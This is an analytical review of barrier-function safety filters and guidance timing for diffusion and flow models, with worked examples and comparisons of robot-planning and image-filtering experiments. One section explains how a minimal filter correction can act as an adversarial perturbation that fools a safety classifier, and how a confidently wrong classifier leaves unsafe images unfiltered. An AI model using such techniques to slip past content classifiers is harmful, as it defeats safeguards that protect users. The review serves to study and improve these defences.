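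The assumption about the drift implies part of this conclusion. On the boundary h is zero, so the drift can't change h there. Near the boundary, the drift can change h only in proportion to the sample's distance from the boundary, so the unguided flow can approach it but never cross it. A sample that is safe when guidance stops therefore stays safe. Kim and colleagues list this as a further assumption, but it follows from the drift bound if L is finite.

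The same assumption implies that an unguided output is unsafe exactly when its starting noise was on the unsafe side of h. This is an odd description of an image generator. Each starting noise in a deterministic flow determines one output, but the set of points that lead to unsafe pictures moves and changes shape during sampling, while the theorem uses one fixed h. The researchers call the drift bound a strong assumption but argue that the drift is usually small by the time a sample gets close to an unsafe picture.

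The proof also has a sign error for samples that are already safe. It uses the inequality

dh/ds ≥ L h + μβ

When h is negative, this follows from the assumptions. The worst drift pushes an unsafe sample deeper at a rate proportional to its depth, so an early push prevents more trouble than a late one. When h is positive, the worst drift pulls the sample back toward the boundary, and the assumptions give only

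dh/ds ≥ −L h + μβ

The weight inside the integral is then e^(−L(s_c − s)), which increases with s. Late pushes count for more because the drift can use up the margin gained by an early push. The same problem applies to unsafe starts, since reaching a positive margin δ means crossing zero and continuing on the positive side, where the sign is wrong.

A one-dimensional example shows that the theorem is false as stated. Let h(x) = x, v = −2x, ∇E = 1 and β = 0.1, and start on the boundary at x = 0. Both assumptions hold with μ = 1 and L = 2. For a deadline of s_c = 1, the left side of the condition is 0.319, so the theorem guarantees a margin of at least 0.3. The actual margin is 0.043. Applying the same total push at the very start lowers the margin to 0.014, and applying it at the very end raises it to 0.1.

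The better timing therefore depends on whether the drift amplifies or cancels a push. The theorem can't determine this for image models, so the argument for an early window relies on experiments.

### Experiments with time windows

Kim and colleagues tested the timing of guidance on three sets of text prompts that other researchers had designed to make an image generator produce nudity, and counted how often a nudity detector flagged the results. In one version of the test, they kept the guidance strength constant and lengthened the window from the first 20 per cent of sampling to the first 95 per cent. In another, they reduced the strength as the window grew so that the total push stayed the same. In the last, they kept the window short and moved it later. In all three versions, the detector flagged the fewest images when guidance began at s = 0 and stopped by s = 0.2 or 0.4.

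The most surprising result is that, in the constant-strength version, a longer window made the results worse. The longer window includes all the early guidance and adds more, so the later guidance must have done harm. The theorem doesn't predict this, because in its condition extra guidance can only help. The researchers attribute the harm to prolonged guidance destabilising the sampling, and they show pictures in which nudity reappears as the window grows.

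They also tested a model that they had deliberately trained until it copied its training images. The guidance pushed samples away from those images, and the researchers measured how similar the most copied 5 per cent of outputs were to the training set:

| Guidance active | Similarity to training images (95th percentile) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.437 | 41.19 |
| s = 0 to 0.2 | 0.338 | 32.44 |
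| s = 0 to 0.4 | 0.328 | 35.66 |
| s = 0 to 0.6 | 0.334 | 36.97 |
| s = 0 to 0.8 | 0.324 | 40.35 |
| s = 0 to 0.95 | 0.317 | 43.07 |

(The paper's main text gives 0.328 for the shortest window, apparently taken from the row below.) Copying, unlike nudity, was lowest with the longest window. But filtering during the first fifth of sampling achieved more than 80 per cent of the total reduction, and every extension of the window made image quality worse.

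Quality also fell in a test of guidance meant to make pictures of ordinary objects more varied. The FID rose from 29.8 without guidance to 31.8 with guidance in the first 22 per cent of sampling and 36.8 with guidance throughout. The evidence that late guidance damages pictures is therefore more consistent than the evidence that it fails to remove unwanted content.

### What happens when a filter stops early

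Gadginmath and colleagues ran the opposite test on their own filter, switching it off at different moments. They generated the same bedroom several times from the same noise, with the same required window and a linear tube. When the filter stopped at s = 0.95, the result looked the same as with the filter on throughout. At s = 0.7, the window was still there, but the thin bars across the glass had disappeared. At s = 0.4, a dark frame remained in the right place, but the view through the window was gone. At s = 0.1, a headboard appeared where the window should have been.

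The researchers see the first of these results as confirmation that the correction fades to nothing late in sampling, but it supports this only for the last 5 per cent. Between s = 0.7 and s = 0.95, when the model fills in fine detail, the filter was still making necessary corrections. This fits poorly with their more general claim that little correction remains by then.

The test also used only one picture and one random seed, and the researchers judged the results by eye. A bigger problem is that a linear tube is still loose when the filter stops early. It allows 60 per cent of the initial violation at s = 0.4 and 90 per cent at s = 0.1. We can't tell whether the model undid the early corrections or the filter had never required much correction. Shrinking the tube to the safe set by s = 0.4 and then turning the filter off would distinguish these explanations.

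### Coarse and fine requirements

One group of researchers found that stopping the filter early worked best, while another found that it destroyed the result. An obvious explanation is that their filters enforced different requirements. The first concerned whether a picture contains a naked person, which depends on overall content that the sampler settles early. The second required 3,500 pixels to match a photograph, which depends on details that it settles late.

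A simple model shows how this could work. Let z be some feature of the sample, and suppose the drift changes it at the rate dz/ds = az. A push of size 1 at time s then has size e^(a(1 − s)) at the end of sampling. A push at the start grows to about 20 if a = 3 and shrinks to about 0.05 if a = −3. Coarse content may behave like the first case while the sample could still become, for example, either a clothed or an unclothed figure, since a small early difference can decide which. Fine detail may behave like the second, because the network recomputes it in the later steps. The same two signs of a appear in the corrected version of the critical-window theorem.

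Research on soft guidance gives this explanation some support. Jaiswal and Farooque prove that at very high noise P(safe | x, s) is nearly the same for every sample. The exact correction toward the conditioned distribution therefore starts small, even though early corrections add least to the bound in the constricting-tube paper. They trained a classifier to estimate this probability and measured the average size of the guidance step, scaled by the noise level. When the top half of an image had to be brighter than the bottom half, the step was 0.14 at the start, peaked at 0.53 around s = 0.3 and had fallen to 0.006 by s = 0.9. When more than 5 per cent of the pixels had to be clearly red, it peaked later, around s = 0.5. This order is expected because the brightness requirement is coarser, although neither requirement involves fine detail.

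The best time to act also depends on the images. In *Spectral Guidance for Flexible and Efficient Control of Diffusion Models*, Moreira, Marques and colleagues (2026) applied guidance in a window covering a fifth of the sampling schedule and varied the window's position. It worked best around s = 0.6 for CIFAR-10, which contains tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, and around s = 0.3 for larger pictures of faces. They explain that large pictures keep recognisable content at noise levels that wipe it out in small ones, so the sampler settles that content earlier as it removes noise. This may be why such an early window worked best in the nudity tests, which used a large text-to-image model.

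Still, the difference between coarse and fine requirements may not be the whole explanation, because the two methods differ in other ways. Safety-Guided Flow pushes on the network's estimate of the finished image, while the constricting tube constrains the noisy sample itself. Early in sampling, the colour of a noisy pixel is mostly noise, so correcting it may have little lasting effect whatever the requirement. Safety-Guided Flow also keeps pushing with its planned strength even when the sample is far from anything unsafe, which could explain the damage from long windows. A safety filter would make no correction there, so leaving it on late need not cause the same damage. The copying results don't fit a simple division between coarse and fine requirements either, since the largest reduction in copying needed guidance almost to the end.

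A hard requirement leaves less choice about when to stop filtering, because the drift can carry the sample back out of the safe set once the filter is off. Only an assumption like the one in the critical-window theorem rules this out. A designer who wants both quality and a guarantee could steer the coarse content early with guidance and leave the filter on until s = 1. If the early steering works, most of the late corrections will be zero.

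## What have tests on robot plans and physical trajectories shown?

Researchers usually test these filters in simulation and score a finished plan by the lowest value of h at any waypoint. If that value is zero or more, every waypoint meets the specification. They also score how well the robot performs its task when following the plan, because a safe plan can still fail at the task.

### The first tests

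Xiao and colleagues began with a maze in which a diffusion model plans a path of 384 waypoints between a given start and goal. They added an ellipse and a boxier "super-ellipse", whose formula uses fourth powers instead of squares, as obstacles. For each obstacle, h is 0 at the edge and −1 at the centre. Without the filter, the planner's worst waypoints reached −0.983 and −0.894. With it, the worst value was less than a millionth below zero.

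The safer plans scored worse in the maze, where the score depends on how much time the robot has left when it reaches the goal. The average fell from 1.016 to between 0.76 and 0.81. Scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.71 to 0.78, which suggests a mixture of good runs and complete failures. If every run scored either zero or one fixed amount, these figures would mean that the filter lowered the success rate from about 67 per cent to about 50 per cent, and that successful runs scored around 1.5 with or without it.

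Simpler methods did no better. Clipping the path to the allowed region worked for the ellipse but left a violation of 0.759 at the super-ellipse. Its average score was 0.754. Soft guidance left violations between 0.79 and 1.00 and lowered the score to about 0.5.

The researchers also planned motions for two simulated legged robots, Walker2D and Hopper, which had to keep their heads below a roof. A stricter version of the specification requires

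z + φv ≤ roof height

where z is the height of the head, v its upward speed and φ a positive constant, so a fast-rising head needs more clearance. For a robot arm, they limited the angles of seven joints, with a similar allowance for speed. The table gives the results for the harder specification in each task.

| Task | Worst h, no filter | Worst h, filter | Score, no filter | Score, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
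| Maze | −0.894 | −0.0000005 | 1.016 | 0.76 to 0.81 |
| Walker2D | −4.891 | −0.00000007 | 0.346 | 0.312 |
| Hopper | −1.862 | −0.00000006 | 0.455 | 0.430 |
| Robot arm | −0.065 | 0.069 | 0.650 | 0.925 |

The filter lowered the legged robots' scores only slightly and raised the arm's score by 42 per cent. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the arm improved because staying within its joint limits helps it avoid collisions in the simulator. When Yang and colleagues reran the filter, it scored 0.283 on Walker2D and 0.435 on Hopper, close to the original figures, but only 0.72 on a block-stacking task with joint limits. The arm's large gain may therefore depend on the setup.

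### Complete paths

Yang and colleagues also counted local traps, the gaps left by stuck waypoints, in 100 maze runs per method. They used obstacles of the same two shapes and a safety margin of 0.01. In the table, a lower acceleration means a smoother path.

| Method | Worst h | Runs with a gap | Score | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, no filter | −0.825 | 0% | 1.572 | 87 |
| *SafeDiffuser*, fixed gain | 0.010 | 100% | 1.435 | 423 |
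| *SafeDiffuser*, slack | 0.010 | 72% | 1.442 | 398 |
| *SafeDiffuser*, moving boundary | −0.003 | 69% | 1.506 | 125 |
| Two-phase flow, no filter | −0.904 | 0% | 1.632 | 88 |
| *SafeFlowMatcher*, no slack | 0.010 | 2% | 1.622 | 108 |
| *SafeFlowMatcher* | 0.010 | 0% | 1.632 | 92 |

*SafeFlowMatcher* matched the score of its unfiltered model. Most of the benefit came from generating a complete path before correcting it, since the version without slack had a gap in only 2 per cent of runs. Filtering the same flow model from the start of sampling with a fixed gain produced a gap in every run.

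The trapped plans scored surprisingly high. Every fixed-gain *SafeDiffuser* plan had a gap, but the average score was 88 per cent of the best, so most of the robots must have reached the goal. The score depends only on whether the robot reaches the goal, and the safety measure checks only planned waypoints, so neither shows whether a robot drove through an obstacle to cross the gap.

Yang and colleagues advertise planning 50 times faster than *SafeDiffuser*, but that figure comes from a version with four correction steps, which left a gap in 17 per cent of runs. Using eight steps left no gaps and was still about 29 times faster. When the method used as many steps as *SafeDiffuser*, it took the same time, so the speedup comes entirely from needing fewer steps.

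*SafeFlowMatcher* is also easier to tune. Its waypoints ended in the safe set for 28 of 30 combinations of the strength ε and the power ρ in its safety condition, compared with only 2 of 30 when the filter acted from the start of sampling. One of the two settings that failed for *SafeFlowMatcher* had the published power of 0.9 and half the published strength, and its worst waypoint ended at −0.101. The published settings therefore work in this maze with only a small margin, as the bound on arrival time would suggest. Very strong corrections caused gaps, which appeared in half of the runs with ρ = 0.1 and ε = 10.

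Two other results are harder to explain. The average score was 1.632 with one prediction step, 1.404 with eight and 1.632 again with sixteen, although more steps should produce a better candidate path. The large spread at eight steps suggests that about one run in seven failed outright, but Yang and colleagues describe the path quality as largely unchanged. When they replaced the closed-form correction with a general solver, the share of 256-step runs with a gap rose from zero to 13 per cent. Both methods solve the same problem, so the solver's numerical tolerance may be responsible.

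The researchers measured how much each filter changed the plans by computing the energy distance between 100 filtered paths and 100 unfiltered ones. This distance is zero when two distributions are the same. It was 0.061 for *SafeFlowMatcher*, 0.097 for the flow model with a filter from the start, and 0.229 for *SafeDiffuser*. The last two also moved waypoints that were far from the part of the path that needed correcting.

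On Hopper, *SafeFlowMatcher* scored 0.917, compared with 0.675 for the flow model with a filter applied from the start. Its lead was smaller elsewhere. It succeeded in 76 per cent of 100 block-stacking attempts, compared with 72 per cent for *SafeDiffuser*, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Conflicting results for the same filter

Dai and colleagues tested *Safe Flow Matching* on a robot crossing a plane and on a simulated arm moving past obstacles absent from its training data. With the filter, every path avoided the obstacles in 1,000 trials of each task. Without it, the same model avoided them in 11 per cent of trials on the plane and 14 per cent with the arm. If the trials were independent, the results imply a failure rate below about 0.3 per cent with the filter.

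The safety filter made the paths less smooth. A measure of how sharply they turn rose from 0.004 to 0.115 on the plane and from 0.10 to 0.17 for the arm. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because the smoothest path is often a straight line through the obstacle. The time to generate a path rose from 0.26 to 0.38 seconds on the plane and from 5.1 to 14.8 seconds for the arm. The results don't include a count of gaps, so they can't be compared with the trap rates in the maze.

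Dai and colleagues also reran *SafeDiffuser* and got much worse results than other teams did. In *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control*, Zhang, Papachristodoulou and colleagues (2025) tested *SafeDiffuser* in two mazes and found no violations.

| Tested by | Task | Result for *SafeDiffuser* |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Maze | Worst h about −0.0000005 |
| Yang and colleagues | Maze | Worst h between −0.003 and 0.010 |
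| Zhang and colleagues | Two mazes | Total violation 0.000 |
| Dai and colleagues | Crossing a plane | 5 to 16 per cent of paths safe |
| Dai and colleagues | Robot arm | 39 to 69 per cent of paths safe |

On the plane, about 11 per cent of the diffusion model's paths were safe without a filter, so two of the three versions of *SafeDiffuser* apparently did worse than using no filter. The scoring may explain part of this. A fixed gain leaves a tiny violation in any waypoint that starts inside an obstacle. If Dai and colleagues counted every negative h as a collision, however small, only paths that never needed correcting would pass. The scoring can't explain everything, because they also show paths from rival methods that visibly hit obstacles or stray far from the training paths. Also, 5.42 per cent of 1,000 trials is not a whole number, so each trial may have produced several paths.

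*SafeFlowMatcher* has conflicting results as well. Yang and colleagues report that its Hopper plans stayed below the roof, but Huang and colleagues found in their test that the plans did not, and blamed the slack term. Yang and colleagues consider slack unnecessary for legged robots and normally set it to zero for them, so Huang and colleagues may have tested a version with slack on.

These disagreements make comparisons between papers unreliable. It is safer to compare results that one team obtained from the same trained model, such as Yang and colleagues' tests with and without a separate prediction phase.

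### Physics and smooth motion

A specification can also concern physical laws. Gadginmath and colleagues applied the constricting tube to the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions trace a butterfly shape. Their diffusion model generates ten seconds of motion at once, as a list of about 1,000 states. The barrier function is

h = 0.001 − average of ‖(zₗ₊₁ − zₗ)/0.01 − F(zₗ)‖²

where zₗ is the state at step l and F(zₗ) is the velocity that the equations prescribe there. The relaxation started at about 16, which is 16,000 times the tolerance, and the filter made most of its corrections before s = 0.4. In the example they plot, the filtered trajectory stayed close to the true solution. The unfiltered one had the right butterfly shape but followed a different route, so someone who judged it by its general appearance would have missed the error.

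The experiment can't have used exactly the printed formula. The formula compares the velocity at the start of each step with the average velocity over the step, and these differ even for an exact solution. For a solution that starts at (1, 1, 1), the squared difference in the first step is about 1.6. Averaged over 1,000 steps, that step alone contributes 0.0016, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.001, so the exact solution fails the specification. The formula also gives a starting violation of about 60,000 for standard Gaussian noise, instead of the reported 16. The code probably scales the quantity differently, so the physical meaning of the tolerance is unclear.

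Their robot test used Push-T, a benchmark in which an arm pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. A pretrained diffusion model plans 16 waypoints at a time, and the filter limits how abruptly the plan changes speed or direction:

h = 1.5 − (1/15) Σ ‖aₛ₊₁ − 2aₛ + aₛ₋₁‖²

Here aₛ is a waypoint, and each term is zero if the waypoints are evenly spaced along a straight line. Over 100 episodes, the average reward was 0.92 both with and without the filter. Unfiltered plans broke the limit an average of 14 times per episode, and filtered plans never did. An unfiltered sampler with 10 steps instead of 100 was much faster but broke the limit 19 times per episode and scored 0.90.

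This is the clearest case of a filter that didn't reduce task performance, although the requirement is fairly mild. The requirement limits an average, so a plan may contain one abrupt change nearly four times as large as it could be if all the changes were equal. Gadginmath and colleagues want smooth plans because sudden movements can damage motors, but the requirement doesn't cover the joins between plans, which also affect the motors. They add that avoiding collisions would require a model of how the arm's actions change its surroundings and its own position.

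### Between the waypoints

A robot has to travel from each waypoint to the next, and the specification usually doesn't cover that movement. Suppose two neighbouring waypoints lie on the edge of a circular obstacle of radius R, at a distance d from each other. The straight line between them cuts into the obstacle to a depth of

R − √(R² − d²/4)

If R = 1 and d = 0.1, the depth is only 0.00125, which a small margin would cover. The depth grows to 0.13 when d = 1, and when d = 2 the line passes through the centre. Local traps are therefore also a safety problem, because a gap between waypoints may lead the robot through an obstacle that every waypoint avoids.

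If waypoints are never more than d apart, a designer can keep the straight segments between safe waypoints outside an obstacle of radius R by enlarging that radius to √(R² + d²/4) in the barrier function. Limiting the spacing requires another barrier function, d² − ‖xₖ₊₁ − xₖ‖². Because this function links each waypoint to its neighbours, the quadratic program no longer splits into one small problem per waypoint.

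### Barrier conditions along planning time

Zhang and colleagues add a condition between consecutive states of the plan:

h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − α) h(xₖ)

Here k counts steps in planning time and α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 1, the condition only requires the next state to be safe. With α = 0.1 and h equal to the distance from a wall, the robot may move at most a tenth of the remaining distance towards the wall in each step. If it starts 1 metre away, it is at least 0.35 metres away after ten steps. The planned motion therefore slows down near the wall, which gives the robot more room for error.

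The speed-dependent joint limit that Xiao and colleagues used in 2023 is the same condition in another form. It requires

xₖ + φ(xₖ₊₁ − xₖ)/Δt ≤ x_max

where xₖ is a joint angle and Δt is the time between waypoints. If we write h(xₖ) = x_max − xₖ and rearrange, we get h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − Δt/φ) h(xₖ), so α = Δt/φ. A designer who wants the arm to allow for its movement over the next five steps would set φ = 5Δt, which gives α = 0.2.

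The condition still checks only the states, not the path between them. For a circular obstacle of radius 1 with h = ‖x‖² − 1, waypoints at (−1.1, 0) and (1.1, 0) both have h = 0.21, so they satisfy the condition for any α, even though the line between them goes through the centre of the obstacle.

### When the robot doesn't follow the plan

To turn a plan into movement, Zhang and colleagues train an inverse dynamics model, a network that estimates which action will take the robot from one state to the next. The robot carries out the first action and then makes a new plan. They assume that such a model exists and that the robot's actions have no limits. The second assumption excludes cases like the car that can't brake in time.

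The tests limited the speed of one joint in two simulated robots, Hopper and Swimmer, and measured violations in both the plan and the resulting movement. They compared three ways of constraining the sampler. Projection moves each intermediate sample to the nearest one that satisfies the constraint, while the primal-dual and augmented Lagrangian methods apply adjustable penalties. The table gives average total violations over ten random environments.

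| Method | Hopper, planned | Hopper, executed | Swimmer, planned | Swimmer, executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.55 | 2.61 | 8.38 | 1.12 |
| Projection | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Primal-dual | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Projection produced perfectly safe plans for both robots, but both still violated the constraints when executing them. On Swimmer, the penalty methods produced slightly unsafe plans but almost no violations in execution. A likely reason is that projection tends to leave samples right on the boundary of the safe region, where a small tracking error can carry the robot outside. Zhang and colleagues show samples ending up on the boundary in a two-dimensional example. Barrier filters that make the smallest correction also tend to leave samples there. On Hopper, however, projection had the smallest total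 violation.

In the unconstrained Swimmer results, the plans violated the limit by 8.38 in total but the robot's movements violated it by only 1.12, so the robot can't have been following the plans closely. Scoring only the plans would have overstated the danger.

A second filter can catch such errors by acting on the robot's controls during execution, using the robot's measured state instead of the planned one, as in the streaming planner by Jang and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues use a controller of this kind between waypoints and list the gap between planning and control as a limitation of their method. Such a filter needs a model of how the controls affect the robot, and it can't prevent a collision that the plan has already made unavoidable. A well-filtered plan makes such a collision less likely, especially if it limits speed near obstacles.

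### Moving obstacles

A plan that was safe when the robot made it can become unsafe when an obstacle moves. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a simulated rolling ball that had to avoid another moving ball. The planner could observe the second ball's current state but not predict its motion, so it rebuilt the barrier condition from each new observation.

Without constraints, the violation rate was 37.7 per cent. Projection lowered it to 25.8 per cent, the primal-dual method to 2.2 per cent and the augmented Lagrangian method to 1.6 per cent. The last two methods also raised the average reward from 646 to about 700 or more. The researchers suggest that avoiding the obstacle happened to bring the ball closer to its target.

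Some violations are likely when the barrier condition treats a moving obstacle as stationary. Suppose an obstacle approaches at 1 metre per second and the robot replans every 0.1 seconds. With α = 0.1 and a clearance of 0.5 metres, the condition lets the robot move 0.05 metres closer in one step. The obstacle also moves 0.1 metres closer, so the clearance falls to 0.35 metres instead of 0.45. If the clearance is below about 0.11 metres, the robot and obstacle can collide within one step even if the plan satisfies the condition.

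If the obstacle's speed is at most w, the designer can allow for the worst case:

h(xₖ₊₁) − wΔt ≥ (1 − α) h(xₖ)

where h is the distance to the obstacle's last observed position. With h(xₖ) = 0.5 and the other numbers as before, the robot must now move 0.05 metres away. This works only if the robot can move away fast enough, which again depends on the limits of its controls.

### Systems without a usable model

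An execution filter must use the derivative of h with respect to the controls. For some systems, engineers can run a simulator but can't obtain this derivative, because they don't have the equations or because contacts and switches make the motion change abruptly. *Safe Planning for Black-Box Systems via MAP Inference with Truncated Diffusion Priors* (Liu, Sun and Zhang, 2026) proposes a planner that needs only the results of trial runs.

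Their diffusion model generates sequences of controls instead of waypoints. The method stops sampling at about the moment when the model has settled on one type of behaviour, and summarises the remaining uncertainty as a Gaussian distribution p(θ), where θ describes the controls. It then looks for the θ that minimises

E(θ) − log p(θ)

The energy E(θ) measures how badly the resulting motion performs the task and how much it violates a barrier condition. The second term keeps the controls close to those in the training data. To find the minimum, the planner repeatedly draws a batch of candidates, evaluates them and shifts its search toward the best. It represents the controls as a smooth curve with a few adjustable points, so it has few variables to search over.

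This approach checks the motion the controls produce, so it avoids plans the system can't follow, provided the simulator is accurate. But safety is now part of the planner's objective, so the planner can trade it against other goals. Suppose the preferred control is 0, safety requires u ≥ 1, and the term from the Gaussian is u²/2. A penalty of w(1 − u) for falling short gives u = 1 if w is at least 1, but u = 0.5 if w = 0.5. With a squared penalty, w(1 − u)², the best control is 2w/(2w + 1), which is always below 1, by about 0.01 even when w = 50.

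Liu and colleagues derive a condition under which their approximate solution still satisfies the barrier condition. A designer can also enlarge the safety margin, then check h along the simulated motion before the robot moves.

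## Can a filter keep forbidden content out of generated images?

A barrier filter can enforce a requirement only if a designer can write it as a function h of the numbers in the output. Robot specifications usually concern distances, angles and speeds, which have simple formulas. Image requirements about the colours of particular pixels also have simple formulas, but requirements about what the picture shows do not.

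### Requirements on pixels

Gadginmath and colleagues required a window of 50 by 70 pixels in a 256 by 256 picture of a bedroom. Each pixel in the window had the barrier function h = e − m‖c − c*‖², so h ≥ 0 meant that its colour c was within √(e/m) of the target c*. In the middle of the window, e = 0.005 and m = 1, so the limit was about 0.07, with each colour channel running from −1 to 1. If all three channels are equally wrong, that is about 5 of the 255 brightness levels in each. In the pictures they show, the window appeared intact with either 50 or 200 sampling steps, but the rest of the room looked worse with 50.

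A second experiment restricted the colours in the lower third of the picture (22,016 pixels). The target was nearly black, e was 0.05, and the weight m rose from zero at the top of the region to 0.5 in the bottom row. The bottom row could therefore differ from the target by about 23 levels per channel, while pixels at the top of the region could take any colour. The model filled the dark region with realistic furniture. With a brown target and smaller weights, it produced a room with a brown carpet.

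The filter enforces everything in the formula, including parts the designer may not have thought about. When the reference patch showed two red pillows on a white background, the white pixels also became part of the requirement, and the model generated pale rooms to match them.

### Requirements on meaning

Nobody can write down a formula for the rule "no nudity", although people can usually tell which pictures break it. A patch of skin-coloured pixels can belong to a face, a wooden desk or a naked body, and the body can appear anywhere in the picture, at any size, in a photograph or a drawing.

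Distance in pixels is a poor test for "no copied image", even though a computer can measure it. In a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, with three color values per pixel, adding 0.1 to every value brightens the picture slightly and changes it by a distance of 0.1 × √12,288, or about 11.1. Replacing a face of 10 by 10 pixels with one whose values each differ by 0.6 changes the picture by only 0.6 × √300, or about 10.4. Under a distance rule, the brightened copy would therefore count as more original than the picture with a different face.

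Other harms come from combining elements that are harmless on their own. Kaippilly Mana, Pawar and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIDIER* that a hateful picture may pair an ordinary person with an ordinary object or activity, for example by associating members of a religious group with weapons. A score for a single unsafe concept can miss such a combination.

### Classifiers as barrier functions

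A designer without a formula can define h as a trained classifier's safety score minus a threshold. One option is CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a text. Gadginmath and colleagues tried CLIP scores and other classifiers in preliminary experiments, and several attempts failed. The classifiers sometimes rated unsafe samples as safe with high confidence. In those cases h was positive and the barrier condition held without correction, so the filter stayed inactive while the sampler produced an unsafe picture. Gadginmath and colleagues don't say how often this happened.

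An active filter can also fool the classifier, because making the smallest change that raises the score is a standard way to construct adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that a classifier gets wrong. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of these numbers, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. The smallest correction that raises the score from −10 (almost certainly unsafe) to 10 (almost certainly safe) changes each number by about 0.01, or 1.3 brightness levels, which nobody would notice. Real classifiers are not linear, but similarly small changes can fool them too. Later sampling steps may remove such changes as noise, but changes made in the last steps stay in the picture.

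The form of the score also matters. If −10 is the log-odds that the picture is safe, the probability of safety is about 0.000045, and a barrier function built on that probability has a gradient close to zero. To reach a probability of one half in a single step, the linear estimate would give a correction about 1,100 times too long. Using the log-odds as h avoids this problem.

The safety theorem guarantees only that the finished sample satisfies h(x) ≥ 0, so none of these failures contradicts it. If h is a classifier's score, an image can meet that guarantee and still contain nudity. Gadginmath and colleagues write that their certificate is "only as meaningful as the barrier function that encodes it". They also acknowledge that the same mechanism could force a model to meet a harmful or deceptive specification.

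Barrier filters for text have the same limit. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) describes one that keeps a toxicity score a set distance below a threshold. Its guarantee covers only that score in an idealised model, not in deployed language models.

### Judging an unfinished picture

Most classifiers learn from finished pictures, so their scores are unreliable while the sample is still noisy. A developer could train a classifier on noisy pictures from every stage of sampling, but Na, Kang and colleagues (2025) note in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that this takes a lot of computation. They instead estimate the finished picture from the current sample and apply an ordinary classifier to the estimate.

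For a flow model with straight training lines, the estimate is x̂ = x + (1 − s) v(x, s), as in *SafeFlowMatcher*. For a diffusion model whose noisy sample is a times the picture plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the formula is

x̂ = (x + σ² ∇log p) / a

The network computes the drift or score at every step anyway, so x̂ takes almost no extra computation. Its gradient takes more computation and memory, because the software has to differentiate through the whole network. In Na and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-to-image model from 2022, this kind of guidance raised memory use from 8 to 45 gigabytes. Storing numbers at half precision lowered it to 23 gigabytes.

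Early in sampling, x̂ is an average of all the pictures the sample could still become, so it is blurry. Its safety score can differ greatly from the average score of those pictures. Suppose a sample will end at −1 or 1 with equal probability, and any value below −0.5 is unsafe. The average is 0, which a classifier correctly rates as safe, but the sample has a 50 per cent chance of ending unsafe.

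The estimate x̂ improves as the noise disappears, and at s = 1 it equals the sample. A tube defined on h(x̂) therefore imposes the right requirement at the end, even if its early scores are misleading. But by the time x̂ clearly shows unsafe content, the sampler may have settled the overall composition, and removing that content could require a large correction.

### Sampling in a latent space

Many text-to-image models sample in a latent space, a compressed representation that a decoder network turns into a picture after sampling. Stable Diffusion v1.5 samples 16,384 numbers, which its decoder expands to the 786,432 values of a 512 by 512 picture. To constrain the picture, Gadginmath and colleagues use the barrier function h(D(z)), where z is the latent sample and D is the decoder. The chain rule gives the gradient of h(D(z)) with respect to z.

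They asked this model for a rustic bedroom with their window photograph in the top right corner. A distinct region appeared in the right place, but it was blurred, had the wrong colours and blended into the rest of the room. They attribute this to the decoder, which is not invertible because several latent samples can decode to similar pictures. They argue that a sample can therefore meet the condition in latent space without the picture meeting it.

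This explanation doesn't work. The finished picture is D(z), so requiring h(D(z)) ≥ 0 constrains the picture itself, whether or not D is invertible. Gadginmath and colleagues state this implication in the same discussion. If the patch was wrong, either h(D(z)) was negative at the end or the code used a different h.

Suppose a decoder has one input and one output, with D(z) = z², and the required output is 1. Both z = 1 and z = −1 work, so the lack of an inverse only gives the filter more ways to succeed. The filter can still miss the target because D is curved. At z = 0.1 the slope is 0.2, so a linear estimate gives a step of 4.95. This takes the sample to z = 5.05, where the output is 25.5. Real decoders are strongly nonlinear, so this kind of linearisation error is one possible cause of the failed window.

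Another possibility is that the decoder can't reproduce this window closely enough. It receives one latent number for every 48 pixel values. If the patch was again 50 by 70 pixels, its 10,500 values are decoded mainly from about 220 latent numbers, with some influence from neighbouring ones. A decoder can draw sharp detail because it has learned what pictures usually look like, but it may not be able to match every pixel of a particular photograph to within 5 brightness levels. If it can't, no filter in latent space can meet the requirement.

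The conditions may also conflict. In pixel space, each pixel had its own three unknowns, so the quadratic program split into 3,500 small problems. In latent space, each unknown affects many pixels, so there may be no values of the few hundred unknowns that satisfy all 3,500 conditions. The paper describes one backward pass through the decoder at each step, which gives the gradient of a single number. The code may therefore have merged the pixel conditions into one, for example by averaging them, in which case good matches in some pixels could make up for bad ones elsewhere.

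Two measurements would help separate these explanations. The final value of h(D(z)), which the researchers don't give, would show whether the filter met its own condition. Searching directly for the latent sample whose decoded patch best matches the photograph, without diffusion, would indicate whether the decoder can produce a matching patch.

Invertibility does matter if a designer encodes the photograph and requires z to stay close to the resulting code. Decoding that code only approximates the photograph, so the decoded patch may miss the target even if z matches the code exactly. One remedy that Gadginmath and colleagues suggest, which would work in either case, is to steer the latent sample roughly toward the requirement and then correct the pixels after decoding. For the window, the correction means adjusting the patch or pasting it in, which meets the pixel requirement but may leave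 a visible seam.

### Pushing away from unsafe examples

Instead of defining a whole category of forbidden pictures, a designer can collect examples and push the sampler away from them. Kirchhof, Thornton and colleagues (2024), in *Shielded Diffusion*, draw a ball of radius r, which they call a shield, around each protected picture y. If the estimated final picture x̂ falls inside a shield, they add

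(r − ‖x̂ − y‖) (x̂ − y) / ‖x̂ − y‖

This is the smallest change that moves x̂ to the edge of the ball. It matches the correction for a round obstacle whose barrier function is the signed distance, except that it acts on the estimate instead of the current sample. When x̂ is outside every shield, the method makes no correction. Usually only one shield is active at a time, so the method can handle very large collections. Kirchhof and colleagues used it with all 1.2 million training images in ImageNet, a standard image collection.

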